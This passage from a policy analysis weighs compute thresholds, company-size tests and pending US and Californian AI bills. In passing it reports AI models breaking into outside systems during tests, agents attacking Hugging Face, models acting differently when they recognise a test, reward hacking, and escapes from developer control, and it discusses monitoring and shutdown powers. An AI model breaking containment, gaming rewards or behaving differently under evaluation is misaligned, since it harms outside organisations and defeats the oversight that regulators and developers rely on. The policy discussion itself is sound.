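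However, a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, only about five times as much. McCandlish's statement supports Hooker's conclusion better than her own comparison does, because it concerns training compute and models at the frontier.

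Hooker also argued that researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute, so nobody can justify a particular number. Astra's test results in August 2026, which surprised even OpenAI, are consistent with this. But Pistillo and colleagues argue that the same uncertainty gives regulators a reason to examine the largest models before anyone knows what they can do. They cite the development of GPT-3, in which models could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved abruptly.

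Hooker also objected that FLOP counts were easy to manipulate, because in 2024 the laws left open many questions about how to count them. That objection has weakened in Europe, where the European Commission's guidelines have since settled several of these questions, including how to count merged models. But Hooker also pointed out that a threshold for single models ignores what several models can do together, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are a serious example.

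Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to a threshold's role as a first filter. They argue that most AI rules, such as those on discrimination or copyright, should not depend on compute at all. The filter argument answers her complaint that two models with equal compute can differ greatly in danger because only one has had safety training. Tests after the filter can tell them apart, but would miss dangerous models too small to reach the threshold.

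### Informing the government

Progress inside companies most hurts a government that wants to anticipate advances in AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that policymakers find it hard to tell how fast AI is advancing because most research happens in the leading laboratories. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers, but it did so voluntarily and redacted much of the resulting report.

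Officials receive no reports about models below the threshold, so they may not notice that it has become too high. Illinois enacted its 10^26 threshold five months before McCandlish's disclosure. Officials lose less information when a developer releases a model shortly before a law takes effect, because they can test a public model themselves.

A company can hand over old records later, as Anthropic did for METR, but officials may have too little time left to act on them. Suppose a laboratory's new model can exploit a type of software flaw that hospitals need six months to repair. If officials learn of this only when other developers are four months from matching the model, the hospitals will finish their repairs two months too late.

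Critics and defenders of thresholds come closest to agreement on this purpose. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that governments should stop using compute to decide which models to regulate, but he would accept reporting requirements at the frontier.

### Requiring safeguards before release

If a developer releases a model before the duties begin, the damage depends on whether the developer can still add safeguards. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 shows that safeguards can be added to a hosted model after release, but not to downloaded copies of an open model. A regulator could therefore require them for hosted models that the rules did not cover at first. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may need a lower threshold for some requirements, both for this reason and because other people can train them further.

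Safeguards that begin at release come too late to prevent accidents inside the company, such as those in OpenAI's tests in July 2026, or the theft of a model's weights. Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger some precautions during training, such as stronger security, as long as the developer could drop them once tests showed the model was safe. These precautions would begin early enough, but only for models above the threshold.

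A model below the threshold may also become more dangerous after release, when users give it more inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this threatens threshold-based regulation as a whole, but adds that performance tends to level off, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much inference compute might waste most of it. Researchers take a long time to get past these plateaus.

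### Sparing small developers

Progress below the threshold does not undermine the aim of sparing small companies from regulation. Cheaper computing is a greater problem because it brings small companies above the threshold. On optimistic assumptions, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, and for a run of 10^25, $7 million. They cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^26 run would cost $7 million after about seven years. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this by covering models above 10^26 only if their training compute cost more than $100 million.

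A defender of the current laws can say that legislators intended to allow progress below the threshold. Legislators expressed concern for smaller companies in SB 53's findings, which supports this view. The defence holds when a small company builds a model whose abilities regulators have already examined in a larger model. The company saves the cost of compliance, and the government already knows about the risk.

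The defence fails when a company with billions of dollars in revenue advances the frontier with a model below the compute threshold, because it gets relief that legislators designed for others. In the three states, the $500 million revenue threshold already spares small companies the heavier duties, so a high compute threshold does little more for them. The defence is also weaker in Europe, where the European Commission can designate a highly capable model even if it is below the 10^25 compute threshold.

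To keep covering the same level of capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold as methods improve, which would bring more small developers under regulation. Heim and Koessler regard this as a dilemma, because the same progress is a reason to lower the threshold for safety and to raise it to limit the regulatory burden.

Ball expected problems whether governments raised the threshold or left it at 10^26. If they raised it to keep up with the frontier, the rules would cover only the largest companies, which he thought already tested their models seriously. If they left it alone, the rules would eventually cover much of the industry, at great expense and with little evidence of harm to justify them.

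The American states left the threshold at 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI's list of May 2026 suggests that most of the industry has not crossed it. This fits Ball's premise that developers save compute, but not his prediction that the rules would soon reach far beyond the largest companies. His confidence in the largest companies is also harder to defend now that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

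### Does a threshold reward haste or concealment?

If a threshold rewards developers for hurrying, hiding their work or finding ways to use less compute, it could make AI more dangerous than it would be with no rule.

Ball makes the argument about compute. American banking law puts heavier duties on larger banks, but banks still want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, already want to use less compute because they have to pay for it, and a threshold gives them another reason. He is right about the direction of the incentive, but a developer that halves the compute of a $70 million training run saves $35 million, far more than it would save by avoiding a Californian transparency report. The additional incentive makes matters worse only if it leads to methods that developers would not have found anyway and if those methods help less careful companies build dangerous models.

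Haste can make a law harmful on balance only if developers release models early because of it and those models are more dangerous as a result. The added danger must also outweigh the law's later benefits:

R × a > N × b

Here R is the number of rushed releases, a is the harm that haste adds to each, N is the number of later releases that the law covers, and b is the harm it prevents in each. If three developers rush and the law then covers 30 models, the rush outweighs the law's benefit only if haste adds more than ten times as much harm per model as the law prevents. One rushed open-weight model with a serious dangerous ability might outweigh that benefit, and so might several ordinary ones if the law achieved almost nothing. The ten releases around the European and Californian deadlines show no general rush, although ten are too few to rule out a moderate one.

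Developers have less to gain from hiding a large training run. According to Transformer, a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. Pistillo and colleagues mention more practical ways around a threshold, such as outsourcing part of the work or using data centres in countries with weaker rules.

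Developers also have less reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities under a compute threshold than under a capability threshold, because those above the compute threshold have the same basic duties regardless of the test results.

Legislators can remove most of the incentive to rush models out before the rules apply by extending the duties to every model still in use, regardless of its release date. This works well for hosted models but poorly for open weights, which nobody can withdraw. A company may also need an early model for only a few months, to generate training data for its successor. And a model below the compute threshold can stay in use indefinitely without becoming subject to the duties.

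### International caps on training

The four laws let developers train models of any size if they fulfil certain duties, whereas an international cap would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a temporary cap of this kind, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". It would rely on chips with built-in usage limits, a global chip register, and controls on production and export. They prefer a limit on compute to one based on dangerous abilities because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

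Progress before the cap raises the level at which everyone stops. If training compute for the largest models grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Under a cap, only the efficiency gains continue. The time they need to produce another twelvefold increase is

log 12 / log 3 ≈ 2.3 years.

One year of negotiation would therefore add as much effective compute as 2.3 years under the cap.

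The argument that a threshold encourages haste is much stronger for a cap than for a reporting rule. A model exempt from a reporting rule normally goes out of date within a year or two, but under an effective cap nobody may train a larger one, so an early lead lasts longer. A government that expects a cap therefore has a reason to finish its largest training run before the cap takes effect. Negotiators could require countries to stop using models above the cap, but inspectors could not confirm that every copy had been deleted.

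Once the cap applies, efficiency gains make it less restrictive each year. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years to hold capability constant. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about $260,000, which many universities and small companies could afford. Inspectors would then have to watch far more organisations, and each run would be easier to hide.

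Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that new methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold, using a broad set of capability tests. The panel could lower it when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. But by then the more efficient model would already exist, and its developer would know how to build another. The proposal includes a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and that margin would also have to cover this delay.

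Stricter enforcement would not solve the problem, because even a chip that counts its operations perfectly cannot measure how much capability they produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI rules and treaties through chips, calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of governance.

Capping something other than compute also has problems. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry use pretraining loss as a shared speed limit. This would account for better pretraining methods, which lower the loss. But according to IT之家, Kaplan objected that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which adds capability without changing the pretraining loss. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can also teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the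 intended goal.

Kaplan's figures suggest that a limit on pretraining could even reduce safety. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He cautioned that newer models are also more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may not be real.

A cap on compute would still slow AI down. On the figures above, effective compute at the frontier would grow threefold a year instead of twelvefold, which could help a government that wants time to prepare defences. The cap would be much less useful to a government that wants to prevent a particular ability. If the ability needs ten times as much compute as the cap allows, efficiency gains would bring it under the cap in about two years.

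## Which threshold designs hold up as capabilities advance?

A compute threshold that never changes becomes easier to stay below each year. Legislators can lower it, tie it to the largest current model, or measure the company instead of the model, but each option has a weakness. The most durable design combines a low compute threshold, a separate test of the company's size, and an official who can change both numbers quickly, but none of the four laws has all three.

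| Design | What it catches | Whom it burdens | Easiest way around it | What keeps it current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | The largest training runs | More developers as computing gets cheaper | Better training methods | A new law or regulation |
| Falling compute line | Roughly the same capability every year | Many small developers | Distillation and inference compute | A yearly estimate of efficiency gains |
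| Line relative to the largest model | The largest runs of each year | A fairly stable number of developers | Better training methods | A reliable figure for the largest run |
| Company line | Everything a large developer does | Large companies, including some behind the frontier | Staying small or moving work to partners | Occasional changes to the dollar figure |
| Compute and company lines together | Large developers' larger models | Large developers only | Dropping below either line | Updates to the compute figure |
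| Pretraining loss | Models that predict text unusually well | Developers near the frontier | More reinforcement learning | A shared test and new limits |

### Fixed, relative and falling lines

The number of models a fixed threshold covers depends on how much computing power developers have and how they divide it among models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number from both quantities in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the compute available for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models by extending a pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large together received roughly ten times as much compute.

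On these assumptions, 165 models (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 (45 to 148) would exceed 10^26. More new models would exceed the thresholds each year than the year before, so an agency that reviewed all of them would have to keep hiring.

The forecast for 10^26 already looks high. An estimated two models exceeded that threshold in April 2025, and three in May 2026. To reach the low end of the forecast's interval, developers would have to release about four more such models every three months from May 2026 until the end of 2028. The starting counts are also uncertain. Kumar and Manning count about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025, but CSIS reported only about eighteen for May 2026.

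A relative threshold could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. The number stays stable because the threshold rises with the largest training run. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, and small developers would not come under the rules merely because computing had become cheaper.

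The weakness of setting the threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run is that other companies' decisions determine which models are covered. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then trains a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 is no longer covered, even though it is no safer than before. The regulator also has to know how much compute the largest run used, and most developers keep that information secret.

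The table compares three ways of managing a training-compute threshold that starts at 10^26 operations, assuming that each year, algorithmic efficiency triples and the largest training run uses four times as much compute.

| Rule for the line | Line after three years | Effective compute available below it, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Never change it | 10^26 | 27 times as much |
| Lower it to hold capability constant | 3.7 × 10^24 | The same |
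| Raise it with the largest run | 6.4 × 10^27 | About 1,700 times as much |

A relative threshold suits a government that wants to see new abilities as soon as they appear, provided they appear in the largest models. It does little against a danger officials already know about, because models with that ability soon fall below the threshold. It also shares the main defect of a fixed threshold at 10^26. If a developer with better methods reaches the frontier using a twentieth of the largest run's compute, a relative threshold misses its model.

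Lowering the threshold avoids both problems but covers many more developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler gave for 2024, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.6 million, and three more years of cheaper chips would reduce that to about $1 million. If testing and paperwork cost $500,000 per model, they would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a $70 million run but 50 per cent to the cost of a $1 million run.

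Kumar and Manning's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how many more models a falling threshold would cover. If the total compute spent on models rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size, each tenfold range contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year. A threshold that falls by a factor of 27 passes through log₁₀ 27 ≈ 1.4 such ranges, which adds about 21 models a year. The real number would probably be higher, because their data come from a list of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones.

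A regulator would also have to estimate efficiency gains correctly. If it assumed that efficiency triples each year when it actually grows sixfold, its threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

Tiered requirements can burden small developers less than full regulation would. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised California's expert group to use compute as an initial filter, combined with exemptions, tiered requirements and capability tests. A developer just above a low threshold might only have to notify the regulator and submit some test results, with heavier duties if those results were worrying. But this design still faces the difficulties of capability testing, including that some models perform differently when they recognise a test.

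### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, notes that the AI Act expressly mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. Even so, the Commission has left the threshold at its original 10^25.

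An early version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators had removed that power by September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and excluded all models below the compute threshold.

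That leaves yearly advice from the California Department of Technology, which must recommend whether the legislature should change the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. If the department recommends a lower threshold on that date and legislators agree during the year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If efficiency triples each year, models below the old threshold could by then have three times as much effective compute as when the department gave its advice.

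The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would be even harder to update. Changing its 10^26 threshold would take practically as much work as passing a new law, because both chambers of Congress would have to pass a joint resolution and the president would have to sign it, unless Congress overrode a veto.

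Opponents of delegating this power reasonably worry that an official who can change the threshold at will could bring a nearly finished model under expensive duties, since companies plan training runs months ahead. Legislators can limit this risk by restricting how much and how often the threshold may change. Officials may also fail to update the threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027, but the original definition would have stayed in force if the agency missed its deadline.

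A law could reverse that default by lowering the threshold by, say, two-thirds each year unless an official publishes reasons to stop the reduction. If officials did nothing, the law would then regulate too many models instead of too few. Small developers would bear the burden if efficiency improved more slowly than legislators had assumed.

LawAI recommends regular reviews, a statement of the law's purpose to guide them, and a body with enough information and expertise to update the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues went further in the report that preceded SB 53, wanting legislators to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. That would matter if training compute stopped being a useful guide to capability, because updating a compute threshold would not fix the problem.

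### Company lines and combined tests

Dean Ball rejected compute thresholds for deciding which models to regulate. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, instead of individual models or their uses. They object that rules on uses can burden the economy even more than rules on models, because every business that applies AI may have to comply. A suitable trigger would be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development.

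A threshold based on a company's total research budget has a clear advantage when progress comes from better methods. A company that halves the compute a training run needs will usually spend the savings on other research, so its total budget does not fall. The rules can also cover everything the company does, including reinforcement learning, internal agents and models it never releases. Distilling a large model into a small one would not change whether the company is covered.

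Company-level thresholds miss small developers with dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues were sceptical of general company measures because a firm with few employees can have great influence in AI. Research spending is a better measure than staff numbers, but $1 billion a year is still a high threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler use, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a company could carry out several in a year and stay below the threshold.

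A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI and more than 500 staff working on AI. The capital measures would cover a well-funded new company before it had customers. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, a company would also have to control AI systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission to be covered. This condition would exclude large companies with ordinary AI products, but it would make the duties depend on capability tests again.

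Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines a compute threshold with a financial one. It would apply to developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The compute threshold Anthropic proposed that month was 10^25 FLOP. The table applies three tests to four hypothetical developers.

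| Developer | California's heavier duties: 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Anthropic's framework | $1 billion research spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: $20 billion AI revenue, $15 billion research, largest model 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Young laboratory: no revenue, $2 billion research, largest model 3 × 10^26 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient laboratory: $100 million revenue, $300 million research, largest model 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
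| Online retailer: $50 billion revenue, little of it from AI, $3 billion AI research, largest model 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

California's test covers none of the four, although the young laboratory would still have the lighter duties. Anthropic's framework covers the two richest laboratories but not the retailer. Only a compute threshold without a company test, such as the EU's, would cover the efficient laboratory.

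A developer can still escape a combined test by dropping below one of its thresholds, as Nvidia did with the 2022 chip rule. How easily depends on where the thresholds are set. To get below 10^25, the leading laboratory would have to cut its training compute by five-sixths, a loss that would take more than a year and a half to make up at a threefold yearly efficiency gain. The compute threshold would still become outdated, but legislators could avoid that by dropping it for developers with the very largest research budgets. This would create some unnecessary paperwork for companies like the retailer.

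Anthropic also has a commercial interest in where the company threshold is set. A $1 billion threshold would exempt smaller competitors, which makes the proposal look less like an attempt to burden them. But it would also exempt the many businesses that buy Anthropic's models, which is good for its sales.

### Two federal proposals

A June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. They later moved the draft's rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

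The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but lets the Commerce Department adjust it by rule. A federal rule usually takes many months of drafting and public comment, but is still much faster than a new act of Congress. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), which relies partly on the sponsors' summary, duties would also increase with the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess them continually.

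Supporters want the government to be able to act sooner. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is no developed market for independent AI assessors yet, so the government must do this work at first and must always be able to step in if private assessors fail.

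The FRONTIER Act could also affect how quickly states change their thresholds. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies would then have one set of rules, but if the Commerce Department left the threshold at 10^26, states might no longer be able to set a lower one. ARI would let Congress override state laws only narrowly, and only if the federal law met ARI's minimum conditions.

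Anthropic's draft bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation. An evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

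Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some harms from AI are irreversible. He also objected that each lab would choose the evaluator that the government would rely on for information, and that the Hugging Face attack would not have met the damage threshold.

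Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft took its damage threshold from California law and that the company was willing to reconsider it. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse of a substantial power. He also noted that the draft would require a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. That answers part of the criticism, since an incident like the Hugging Face attack would apparently have to be reported. But the court could not have halted a model because of it unless a much larger harm was likely to follow.

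Neither proposal had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill the old Congress does not pass has to start again in January.

### California's next rules

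California may move first. On 18 November 2026 the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested after that year's incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces three main changes, none of which is a new compute figure. The state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input.

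A state standard and independent testing during development would fix some problems that a lower compute threshold would not. SB 53 lets companies write their own standards, so a lower threshold would mainly bring more models under rules chosen by their developers. A state standard would set a fixed minimum for the heavier duties. Independent testing during development could reveal dangerous abilities before a company began to rely on the model.

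It is less clear who would have to comply. The governor's announcement promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes standards for every large frontier company. The difference matters because independent testing at every stage would be expensive for a start-up, and Wiblin says there are too few qualified evaluators to examine even every leading laboratory in depth. Legislators will still need a threshold, and if they keep 10^26, a developer could avoid the stronger duties the same way it can avoid the current ones.

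The recommendations would also create a new kind of threshold, based on how companies use their computing power. Companies would report every quarter how they divide it, including the share they use for AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. This threshold would cover internal use, and it measures an activity that can speed up progress regardless of the size of any one model.

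A cap on the share of a company's chips used for automated research lets the company use more chips for that research as its total supply grows. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with a million chips can use 200,000, and if it doubles its supply, it can use 400,000. Better methods would also let the same number of chips do more research. A cap on the total number of chips used for automated research would prevent the increase from a growing supply, but the state would need to revise it as methods improved, just like a cap on training compute.

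The definition of AI research is another weakness. An agent that speeds up a company's general software work may also speed up its training runs, so the company could classify the same work as either AI research or general software. Wiblin warns that drafters must prevent this. He also notes that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, did not mention the cap when he welcomed the other recommendations.

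*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), examines how to apply the rules California already has. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. It describes SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws, while government bodies check what companies claim. On that view, leaving out a frontier laboratory is a serious mistake even if its models prove harmless, because legislators lose the evidence they wanted.

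AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers required transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for flexible duties, but it doesn't settle which developers those duties should cover. A developer the threshold doesn't cover need not publish anything. Transparency requirements therefore depend on an up-to-date threshold at least as much as detailed safety rules do.

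### Measures of pace

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, bases his proposed speed limit for the industry on log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. For a test text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, and so on. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

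Pachocki expects important new abilities to emerge at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test. He proposes that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross it only after reaching a specific safety milestone, such as a new way to monitor models' reasoning. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman supported the idea.

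Better pretraining methods lower a model's loss, so a developer cannot use them to stay within a loss threshold, as it could with a compute threshold. thezvi quotes a METR employee who considers a loss threshold much better than compute alone for this reason. The developer can also measure loss during training, before the model has a chance to act on anything. But it cannot measure the final loss before training, so it would have to rely on forecasts when planning a run.

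The score is loss per token, so it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,105. If one developer's system splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model scores 0.85. If the other's splits it into 1,700, its model scores 0.65 and appears to have crossed Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put its models much closer to a limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion.

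A test text shared by all developers would be harder to arrange. OpenAI uses its own private code, and competitors could train on it if OpenAI gave it to them. An independent body could test every model on a secret text, but it would need access to unreleased models and a new text whenever the old one leaked.

Pachocki acknowledges several other limitations, listed in Mint's *Explained*. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task, and it misses gains from reasoning, the subject of Kaplan's objection. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either. As models approach it, smaller changes in the score will represent larger gains in ability, so a threshold set slightly too low could allow large gains.

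The limit would also leave little time for a decision. At the rate Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, a model series would pass from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. Developers would therefore have to agree on the safety milestone well before anyone reached the range.

Regulators could base thresholds on how much AI speeds up research, but measurements of this are still imprecise. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so it could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed a legal threshold that required extra safeguards once the pace doubled. Quarterly figures on the computing power a company puts into automated research are easier to check, but they don't measure how much faster the research advances. For now, both measures would work better as reasons to investigate than as automatic limits.

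### Remedies for timing

Changing the threshold does not help while a law is waiting to take effect. The simplest remedy is a shorter lead time, though California's options illustrate the political difficulty. Legislators could begin considering the November recommendations on 7 December. Wiblin describes three routes, and the table compares them from 1 January 2027, assuming a four-month doubling time.

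| Route | Vote needed | When the duties could begin | Growth in capability by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill passed in 2027 | Simple majority | January 2028 | 8-fold |
| Special session that ends in late March 2027 | Simple majority | About late June 2027 | 2.8-fold |
| Urgency bill signed in late March 2027 | Two-thirds of both houses | Immediately | 1.7-fold |

Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so an urgency bill is possible, but a few members could then demand weaker rules in return for their votes. A special session needs fewer votes, but the new governor would have to call it. Either route would leave little time to license evaluators and write standards, and companies might have to meet duties that officials could not yet explain or enforce. Legislators could reduce this problem by starting simple duties at once and leaving audits until later,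 as Illinois did.

A law could also remove most of the incentive to release models early by giving hosted legacy models only a few months to meet the new rules. This would most affect customers who rely on older models with few users, because a company may withdraw those models instead of paying for tests, and the customers would then have to switch. A regulator might therefore ask for new risk assessments and reasonable safeguards but not for retraining, much as the European Commission does.

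Interim duties could protect against irreversible actions. From the day legislators adopt a law, large developers might have to keep records of their training runs, report serious incidents and give notice before publishing the weights of a very capable model. Records and reports would cost most companies little. A notice period would delay researchers and businesses that rely on open models, including many that pose no danger, so it would make sense only for the few models whose release could do lasting harm. The government would also need somebody to read the notices, perhaps before it had set up the agency to enforce the full law.

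Duties that begin with training or internal use would cover the months before release. California's recommendations would extend independent testing to those stages, and Anthropic's draft bill would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz considers this a major improvement and says it would have been politically impossible before the Hugging Face attack.

Duties at these stages would also interfere most with research. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers, and outside testers would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Early in training, nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do, so some of this effort would go into models that turn out to be harmless. A law could limit the waste by requiring only security and monitoring at first, then also requiring tests at set points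 during training or before staff give the model access to the internet.
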